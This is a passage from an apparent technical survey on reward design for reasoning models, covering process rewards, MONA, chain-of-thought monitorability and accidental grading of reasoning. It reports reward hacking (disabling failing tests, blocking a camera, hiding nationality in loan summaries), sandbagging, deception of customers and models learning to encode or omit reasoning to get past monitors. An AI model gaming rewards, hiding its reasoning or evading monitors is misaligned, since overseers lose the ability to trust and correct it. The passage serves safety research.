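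The push is also weak when the model rarely writes the right kind of reasoning. With α − β = 0.4, it is 25 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. At p = 0 there is no push, however useful the reasoning would be. A few example solutions should help most here. The lack of a push is also why the loan model never learned to cite nationality.

If a model answers much more accurately with its written reasoning than without it, the reasoning is helping, but it may not give the real reason for the answer. The loan model's slanted analyses and the irrelevant maze records both accompanied better answers. Honest reasoning should be most common where the model has to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, because replacing those results with misleading ones would usually lead to a wrong answer.

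What happens as models become more capable is less clear. Stronger models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which should weaken the push. But they also tend to write better reasoning before training starts, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments sufficiency generally rose in the largest model. That model had only 7 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show which effect is stronger in much larger models.

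## Scoring the steps, and limiting how far back credit travels

Final scores don't show which steps were sound, so some developers also give a reward for each step. Whether this makes training safer depends on where the step scores come from and on whether a step can still earn credit for what happens after it.

### Two things called a process reward

Researchers use "process reward" both for scores derived from later outcomes and for judgments of the step itself. Outcome-derived scores, such as Math-Shepherd's labels, come from sampling continuations from a step. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, the step counts as reliable if those continuations often reach the right answer. A person or a model can instead judge the step directly by reading it and deciding whether it is valid.

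In math, the two usually agree, because a wrong step tends to lead to a wrong answer. They differ when a bad step raises the chance of success. Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program, and 40% of its attempts from the current point pass the tests.

| Next step | Attempts that then pass | Outcome-derived score | Reviewer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 70% | +0.30 | good |
| Disable the failing test | 95% | +0.55 | unacceptable |
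| Add a missing test that exposes another bug | 30% | −0.10 | good |

The outcome-derived score favors disabling the test over fixing the bug, because the checker only counts passes. A reviewer who reads the edit can reject it without knowing whether the attempt later passed.

The term "process reward" often obscures this difference. *ProcessThinker* (2026) uses it for the success rate of continuations. Training with this reward improved an 8-billion-parameter model on four video reasoning benchmarks, but the reward was noisy and took a lot of compute to calculate. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) criticizes step reward models trained on final scores because they don't assign credit according to whether each step is correct. It proposes tracing a failure to the weakest step. This should help when an attempt fails, but if an attempt passes with a disabled test, there is no failure to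 trace.

A judge may also be shown the outcome without scoring it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct final answer and had it label each step as valid or invalid, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

### Early comparisons on math problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process-based and outcome-based supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. In the process-based version, the model imitated human-written solutions. In the outcome-based version, it started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions, trained on those with right answers, and repeated this.

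They also trained two reward models that give a score after every step. One learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other learned from 9,856 human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In testing, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column below shows how often a right answer came with at least one mistake in the reasoning, according to human raters.

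| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with flawed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then final answers | majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Final answers only | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Outcome-trained reward model | same reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
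| Imitation, then outcome-trained reward model | same reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then step-trained reward model | same reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The two basic versions gave right answers about equally often, but the outcome-based one used flawed reasoning more often. One of its solutions claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The starting point probably explains much of the gap, since the same final-answer training produced far fewer flawed solutions when it began from the imitation model. The percentages are also rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

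Human step labels added little to the outcome-trained reward model. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that the agreement may be specific to math, where a wrong step rarely helps reach the right answer. In the coding example, a reward model trained on test results would learn to give a high score to disabling the tests.

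*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

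This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On recent science and math exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large reward model instead of people to label them. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Labeling mainly convincing wrong solutions made the step labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

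Lightman and colleagues trained the model to write its solutions step by step, but they did not use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the judge gave those solutions. Their results show that a step judge can pick good solutions from a fixed pool. They did not test whether the judge stays accurate once a model is trained to raise its scores.

### What happens when a model trains against a step judge

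A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to find text that its judge overrates. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models against existing step reward models, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Adding up the scores is one likely cause. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes the usual value of a step as the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, and proposes using the minimum of those scores instead. If a judge gives every sound step 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 without discounting, and padding it with five harmless restatements raises the total to 9. With the minimum, both versions earn 0.9.

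Padding also appeared in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which used a judge to check whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to a source text. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information, so the method needed an extra penalty for them.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes a right answer unreachable, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − hₜ), which is never above zero, so padding can't raise the total. Adding up the rewards gives the logarithm of

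(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

which is the predicted probability of a right answer after T steps. This is a form of potential shaping. In reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as a checker that knew the answers. However, it resists gaming because it ties each step to the final result, so it would still reward disabling a test if the checker accepted the program.

The method often failed to choose a correct finished solution when one was available. Given 128 solutions to each MATH problem, it chose a correct one for only 56.6% of the problems, although at least one was correct for 90.2%. It still did better than the standard step reward model, at 54.6%, and majority voting, at 44.8%.

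*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits the damage from noisy scores by counting step rewards only when the final answer is right. This would withhold step rewards from a polished but wrong solution, but not from the program with the disabled test.

Models that judge steps can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step reward models usually generalize poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to critique each step.

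Some researchers therefore use programs to check the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge brings back the opacity and gaming that automatic answer checkers had removed. Its method instead checks each step against a declared type. A type check can confirm that a step produces the right kind of object, but not that the step was a good idea. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier on those labels to read proofs written in ordinary language. The labels have a firmer basis than a model's judgment, but the verifier is still a learned model that training could exploit.

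### Different rewards for different spans

In the bandit description, a response is one action with one reward, so a score for the reasoning and a score for the answer can only be added together. In the token-level description, each span of tokens can receive its own credit.

*EchoChat* (2026), which trains a model for empathetic spoken dialogue, divides each response into perception, inference, strategy and reply spans. It compares each span with the corresponding span in other responses and uses the result to give that span's tokens their own advantage. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) similarly scores the steps of a model that collects evidence from long documents. If the model adds a useless piece of evidence and later drops it, the tokens that added it can get negative credit and the tokens that dropped it can get positive credit.

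Separate rewards don't necessarily change what training reinforces, though. Suppose the reasoning earns a reward c and the answer then earns a reward a. The table shows three ways to assign credit.

| Method | Credit for reasoning tokens | Credit for answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with the rewards added together | c + a | c + a |
| Token-level, with credit for later rewards | c + a | a |
| Token-level, with no credit for later rewards | c | a |

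With fresh samples, the bandit gives the same expected update as the token-level method that credits each token with later rewards. The reasoning is complete before the answer begins, so its reward c acts as a baseline for the answer tokens and cancels on average. The expected update changes only if the reasoning tokens stop receiving the answer's reward a, which the bandit can't arrange because it can't separate the reasoning from the answer.

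*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the credit for later rewards, despite describing its method as decoupled. After each step k, it measures ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the right answer. The step's reward is the amount by which ℓₖ exceeds its previous maximum, or zero if it doesn't:

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))

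If ℓ starts at −2.0 and the next three values are −1.5, −1.8 and −1.4, the steps earn 0.5, 0 and 0.1. Comparing each value with the previous maximum stops a model from earning rewards by repeatedly lowering and raising its confidence.

These scores are based on the right answer, so they don't measure whether a step is valid. A step that copied the answer from a leaked key would score very well. The method adds up the scores in each response, compares the total with those of other responses, and gives the result to every reasoning token, so all the steps in a response get the same credit.

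A separate reward for correctness and format then applies to the full response, including the reasoning. Apart from the normalization and division by length, this matches the middle row of the table. Masking removes noise from the answer tokens, but the outcome reward still applies to the reasoning.

On SCQ5K-EN, one of the paper's benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% before training, 62.0% after training with GRPO, and 73.0% after training with this method. With this method, it also scored 13.3% on AIME 2025, or about four problems out of 30. The AIME score fell to zero without another component of the method, which trains the model to imitate its own correct responses.

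### MONA: approval without credit from later results

*MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cuts off credit from later rewards as a safety measure. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in an unwanted way through two or more steps that wouldn't be enough on their own.

A step here is a whole action, such as one message or one tool call. Training works as follows:

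1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer scores how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The update credits the action with this approval and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next action, which the overseer scores separately. None of that score flows back to the earlier action.

For action aᵢ in state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of

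r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

where γ is the discount factor. MONA maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In effect, each step becomes its own contextual bandit. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current approval, but not later states or rewards.

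One of the MONA paper's three test environments shows how MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose that simple and thorough tests both score 0.9, and that the code then earns 0.95 with simple tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the sum of both scores, which is 1.85 for simple tests and 1.40 for thorough ones, so training favors simple tests. MONA credits that step only with the tests' own score of 0.9, so it favors neither kind. If simple tests scored higher because they were easier to get right, MONA would favor them too.

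In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too simple. This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA but did worse on thorough tests it hadn't seen. The pattern appeared across ten runs of each method. The two methods used the same step scores and differed only in whether credit traveled back from the second step. However, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and this prompt may have affected what it learned.

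The second environment is a loan task, which Arditi and colleagues later adapted for the experiment in the previous section. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicts the right decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

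With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Changing the applicant's nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but left the MONA model's about the same.

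The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get reward for pushing both into the hole. With the original neural-network training, ordinary reinforcement learning produced camera-blocking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA produced camera-blocking in 0.0% of episodes and the intended behavior in 99.9%.

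Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps the agent in the camera environment optimized over. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera more often. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, so a developer with a poor overseer may have to accept more risk or a less capable agent.

MONA loses its benefit if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each attempt, and the result served as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. Scores from sampled continuations, like those in the coding example, are therefore unsuitable for MONA, even though many papers call them process rewards.

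### What MONA costs, and a later reproduction

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention the Go program AlphaGo, whose famous move 37 looked like a mistake to experts. An agent trained only on those experts' approval would probably not have learned to play it.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. The steps therefore have to be small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and it is unclear how small that is for a very capable model. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could manage by detecting and correcting reward hacking.

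*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the camera environment and tried to replace its ideal overseer with a learned one. The 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from data that the original team released, which Heath checked without repeating the full training. The learned overseer used two classifiers to estimate the probabilities of intended behavior and cheating, and its approval was the first probability minus the second.

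With the best learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This isn't yet evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely succeeds may also fail to cheat. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back.

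### The argument for process-based feedback

The safety argument for judging steps instead of results has five premises:

1. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including strategies that the designer would reject. The blocked camera is a clear example.
2. On some important tasks, overseers can't measure results reliably, or the agent can influence the measurement. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that changes its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Developers can penalize this only if they notice it. The premise is much weaker for math problems with known answers.
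3. Overseers can tell whether a single step is acceptable. This is the most doubtful premise for highly capable models, because current judges already make mistakes on difficult math, and a series of steps that each look reasonable may do harm together.
4. A step gets no credit for later results. Judging the steps doesn't ensure this, since ordinary training in the MONA experiments used the same step scores and still produced cheating.
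5. The resulting agent is useful enough that developers will choose it over one trained on results. MONA did well in its three environments, but they were small, and Heath's agent did poorly.

If the first four hold, training won't reinforce a multi-step plan whose steps an overseer would reject. The model might still follow such a plan for other reasons, such as habits from earlier training.

The main objection to scoring the reasoning is that training then optimizes the same text an overseer reads. Suppose a model writes that it will disable a test, and the judge gives this sentence a low score. Training can raise the score by making the model stop cheating or by making it stop mentioning the plan. MONA doesn't rule out the second outcome, because the deception takes only one step and the wording affects the approval immediately. The objection applies to any reward computed from the reasoning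 text, including the rewards Yu and colleagues added.

A small experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that this can happen. A 3-billion-parameter model was rewarded partly for getting past a monitor, and in some runs it learned to leave information out of its reasoning or encode it. In other runs, it didn't manage to do this while also solving the task. The tasks were simple equations, so the results don't show how easily a large model would learn to mislead a monitor on harder ones.

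Removing the pressure doesn't guarantee honest text either. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The model still encoded nationality in the summary without mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the reward had few open mentions to reinforce.

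Safety researchers have disagreed about which risk matters more. Some favored process-based feedback because it selects steps that people endorse, while others preferred outcome rewards because they put no direct pressure on the reasoning. The objection to process-based feedback is weaker if the overseer scores only actions, such as an edit to a test file, and never sees the reasoning behind them. The reasoning is then under only indirect pressure, as with an outcome reward, but the pressure comes from approval of a single action instead of the result of the whole task.

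## Which rewards reach the reasoning text, and what a monitor can still read

Developers who want a model's reasoning text to stay informative often decide not to score it. This removes one source of pressure, but a reward for the answer still changes the reasoning that comes before it.

### What an answer reward does to the reasoning

Split a response y into reasoning z and an answer o, and suppose that the reward has two parts:

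R(x, y) = A(x, o) + C(x, z)

The answer reward, A, depends only on the answer, such as a checker's score. The reasoning reward, C, depends only on the reasoning text, such as a judge's score for the steps or a penalty on length.

The bandit's gradient then has a term for the reasoning and a term for the answer. As in the previous section, the reasoning reward cancels on average in the answer's term, which leaves

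∇J = E[(A + C) × ∇log π(z | x)] + E[A × ∇log π(o | x, z)]

The token-level description gives the same result when each token gets credit for all later rewards. Setting C to zero therefore leaves every reasoning token with the multiplier A. To remove A as well, a trainer would have to stop reasoning tokens from getting credit for later rewards, as MONA does between actions, or leave those tokens out of the update. Either way, the model would have little chance to learn which reasoning leads to right answers.

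Let Ā(z) be the average answer reward after reasoning z. Replacing A with Ā(z) in the first term doesn't change the expected update, so an answer reward treats two pieces of reasoning alike if they lead to equally good answers on average. C can still favor one of them. Suppose the model writes its working in full sentences half the time and in shorthand the other half, and answers correctly 80% of the time either way. The answer reward favors neither style, but if C adds 0.1 for full sentences, they get an advantage of +0.05 and shorthand gets −0.05.

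Rewarding only the answer can still remove reasoning that a monitor would want to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) mentions that a model may find it easier to reach high-reward answers if it avoids lines of thought that sometimes lead to low-reward ones. Suppose a model considers a shortcut in 10% of its responses, takes it in half of those, and never takes it otherwise. A grader that reads only the answer gives −1 for the shortcut and 0 for anything else. The average reward is −0.5 when the model considers the shortcut and −0.05 across all responses, so considering it has an advantage of −0.5 − (−0.05) = −0.45. Training will therefore make the model consider the shortcut less often.

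In this example the shortcut also becomes rarer, so the monitor hasn't lost much. It would be worse if the model took the shortcut just as often without writing about it. Writing about it would then have an advantage of zero, and the answer reward would not help preserve the written evidence.

### Which reasoning rewards do damage

Direct pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative, as OpenAI found in 2025, but in some experiments the text stayed readable under such pressure. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) proposed a way to predict the outcome before training, by asking whether reasoning that earns a high C can also describe the work needed for a high A.

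| Answer reward | Reasoning reward | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes tests that the model can cheat | Penalty for reasoning about cheating | in conflict | An accurate account of cheating scores badly |
| Code passes tests that the model can cheat | Bonus for writing in capital letters | orthogonal | The model can describe any plan in capitals |
| The solution is correct | Bonus for sound steps, penalty for flawed ones | aligned | Writing sound steps also improves the answer |

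They predict that monitorability falls when the rewards conflict, stays about the same when they are orthogonal, and improves when they are aligned.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in two environments. In one, the model tracks a series of coin flips and reports the final state, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model writes code containing a backdoor, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. They trained models on different pairs of rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that works through the prompt. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability.

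Whether a reasoning reward is safe or harmful depends on the reward it is paired with. In the coin task, a length penalty conflicted with the answer reward because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with confidence. On a task that needs only a line of working, the same penalty might be orthogonal to the answer reward. To classify the pair, a developer has to know what work the task requires, which may be hard for a large mix of training tasks. "Orthogonal" means only that suitable text exists, and training may not find it.

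The reasoning reward and the answer reward both scale the gradient for the same reasoning tokens. This doesn't match the description by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which the reasoning reward acts on the text and the answer reward acts on the computation behind it. It is safer to say that only the reasoning reward can differ between texts that lead to equally good answers.

The framework also assumes that reasoning is transparent before training begins, and it mainly covers tasks that the model needs the reasoning text to complete. The loan model from two sections ago meets neither condition well. It rarely gave nationality as a reason even before training, so training could not make its reasoning much less transparent.

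*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports a harder case for the framework. When training used only a task reward, so that C was zero, a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in two of the three main environments. One involved solving math problems and the other translating mathematical statements into Lean. Both had a flaw that let the model earn full reward with a worthless answer. The model could exploit the flaw without writing out any reasoning, so these cases fall outside the framework's main scope. They still show that a developer can lose the reasoning as a source of evidence without scoring it.

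### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Developers need to measure whether this happens in large models. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations with 24 environments, using the three kinds of test described in the first section. One evaluation adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case and tests whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model. In another, human experts list every theorem that could solve a physics problem, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning. A third gives the model an impossible coding task, so the model must have cheated if the tests pass.

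The score is sensitivity times specificity, and a monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose it because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts other common scores. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cases with misbehavior and 99% of cases without it scores 0.98, however common misbehavior is. Its F1, a standard measure of classifiers, is 0.99 if half the cases involve misbehavior but only 0.17 if one in a thousand does. The score is therefore better for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect when misbehavior is rare. At one case in a thousand, this monitor raises about ten false alarms for every real case it catches.

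The first kind of test can also overstate a monitor's sensitivity, because nobody can tell whether a given answer was due to the change in the input. Suppose a model guesses among four options, and a hint raises its rate of choosing the hinted answer from 25% to 85%. The hint must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for sensitivity. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint accounts for 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the real cases and still get full marks.

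The tests with known solutions measure only sensitivity. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used the wrong method, since it may have chosen the right theorem and made an arithmetic error.

Guan and colleagues found most of the leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and the final answer. Monitoring worked less well on some tasks, including those with broken tools, where a model could simply claim to have finished. A model can tell a lie that simple without writing out a plan for it. OpenAI also found very low scores on a test of whether the model agrees with a user to please them.

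All the monitors were OpenAI models, and they may be better at interpreting reasoning written by other OpenAI models. Comparisons with other companies' models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between versions of the same model.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The study followed two large training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose considerably in the first steps of reinforcement learning and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't materially reduce monitorability at this scale. They studied only two runs, though, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline with much more training.

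Scores on three of the simpler evaluations did fall during the o3 run. In two of them, the model was also writing less reasoning. The third tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later traced that fall to noise. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, but with 30 samples per condition, it still appeared by chance to sandbag on some problems, and the monitor was marked down for not detecting it.

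The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and scores the monitor on the rest. Using the same samples for both would favor problems that appear to show an effect by chance. With this method, too few problems qualify after about step 600 for a meaningful score, because a better-behaved model produces less misbehavior on which to test a monitor.

Reasoning length explains much of the pattern. Monitorability generally rose when the researchers set a model to reason for longer, and during training it tracked the number of reasoning tokens. The implementation details from earlier sections are therefore relevant to oversight. For example, removing one divisor from GSPO lengthened responses by half or more, which might change how much a monitor can learn from them, though none of these studies tested this directly.

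Guan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. A developer who plans to run a large model with little reasoning can often use a smaller model with more reasoning instead. The smaller model is much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, although it needs more computation per answer. They call this loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Since they trained each model only once, the size of the tax is uncertain.

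Another way to get more text is to ask the model a follow-up question about its answer, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". Showing the monitor the model's reasoning before its reply to this question improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Showing it only the reply helped less, since the reasoning revealed more than the reply did.

To test the evaluations, the researchers also trained small models with rewards designed to make the reasoning less informative. The evaluations detected the loss. But when these rewards were limited to three topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed it.

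### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

These evaluations measure monitorability after training has shaped it, but a developer could also train for it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposes a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer when the prompt is already known.

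The trainer samples n responses to a prompt, as GRPO does anyway. For response i, with reasoning zᵢ and answer oᵢ, the reward is

[log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log mₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)] / |oᵢ|

where mₖ stands for the mean over all n pieces of reasoning and |oᵢ| is the length of the answer. Suppose there are two responses and the first has a one-token answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other response's reasoning, the mean is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is 0, because reading the reasoning didn't help to predict the answer.

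The same paper proves that if the reasoning carries I nats of information about some property of the answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits), reading it can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). With 0.02 nats, that is 20 percentage points. Information about the answer is necessary for this gain but doesn't guarantee it. The reasoning might help predict a program's wording but not whether the program cheats, or it might carry the information in a form that the monitor can't interpret.

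Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turned this reward into a separate training stage, with no task reward and no monitor. They made three changes:

- They capped the reward within each group, so that the most informative quarter of the reasoning all earns the same and training concentrates on the rest.
- They penalized changes in how the model gets from a given piece of reasoning to an answer. This makes it costly to give familiar words a new, private meaning.
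- They applied the information reward only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty only to the answer tokens, which is a use of separate rewards for separate spans.

One experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model that previous training had left prone to cheating and hard to monitor. A program counts as cheating if it passes the tests the model can see but fails a hidden one. The last column is the average sensitivity times the average specificity, as in OpenAI's score.

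| Further training | Programs that cheat (%) | Correct programs (%) | Cheating flagged (%) | False alarms (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Information reward with penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 | 0.44 |

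Reasoning length was about the same in the second and third rows, so length alone can't explain the gain. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it leads to few false alarms and writes more correct programs. The version without the penalty scores higher on the product, so the choice depends on how much false alarms matter. Even with the preferred version, the monitor misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

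Most of the improvement in behavior came from the model writing different reasoning. The starting model could already turn that new reasoning into correct code. Training exposed the old plans but also replaced many of them, even though correctness was not part of the reward.

Another test used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant conversations, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The reasoning stayed about the same length. In a third test, Anwar and colleagues first trained a model to reason briefly, which lowered a score that combines legibility and coverage, the two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. On hard science questions, the new stage recovered 56% of the drop in score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition math, it recovered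 only 24%, and a plain reward for length did about as well there.

A model might earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected, the monitors did almost as well.

This is promising evidence that reasoning damaged by training can be repaired. But the method scores the reasoning text, which many developers have promised not to do. The argument for it is that no particular monitor supplies the reward, so the model isn't directly trained to satisfy one. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way could still get better at managing what it writes. They have not yet established whether the gains would survive further training or hold in a model that actively tries to evade monitoring.

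### When reward code could read the reasoning by mistake

A policy of not scoring the reasoning works only if the training code follows it. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from graphical computer interface tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and math environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

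In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score how good a response looks. Such a reward depends on the reasoning and the answer together, so it can't be cleanly separated into A and C. Nobody designed it to favor any kind of reasoning, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the model reasons, but thinks it plausible that the error somewhat affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

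The other evidence in the report is mixed. Replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on math problems, which suggests that it wasn't using a hidden code there. In a test where the model tries to complete a secret task unnoticed, it succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the increase can't be attributed to the error. A copy trained without the error would be a better comparison.

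Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error as one of several. An earlier fault had exposed the reasoning to scoring in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid it. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, is less worried about these models than about what the errors reveal about Anthropic's procedures. If a developer can't be sure that training went as planned, its safety evaluations are harder to trust. Future models will also leave less room for mistakes.

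Redwood argues that the 8% error would have been easy to find by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For an error that affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is only 1%. Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning z, leaving the rest of the response alone, and checking whether the reward changes. This test is easy to automate and would work better for rare errors. Redwood estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

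The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs for this pressure and found that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. In the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could read the reasoning scored 1.5% of the responses.

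OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training without the error and got a similar score. Redwood mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence goes about 80% of the way to removing the concern the incident raised.

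It remains uncertain whether the training suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the graders marked it down only in those. That would be about 15 responses in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error), too few to show up in an average over thousands of scores. In a very large training run, those penalties could still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The monitorability score might not change, because the model would reason as openly as before about everything else. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

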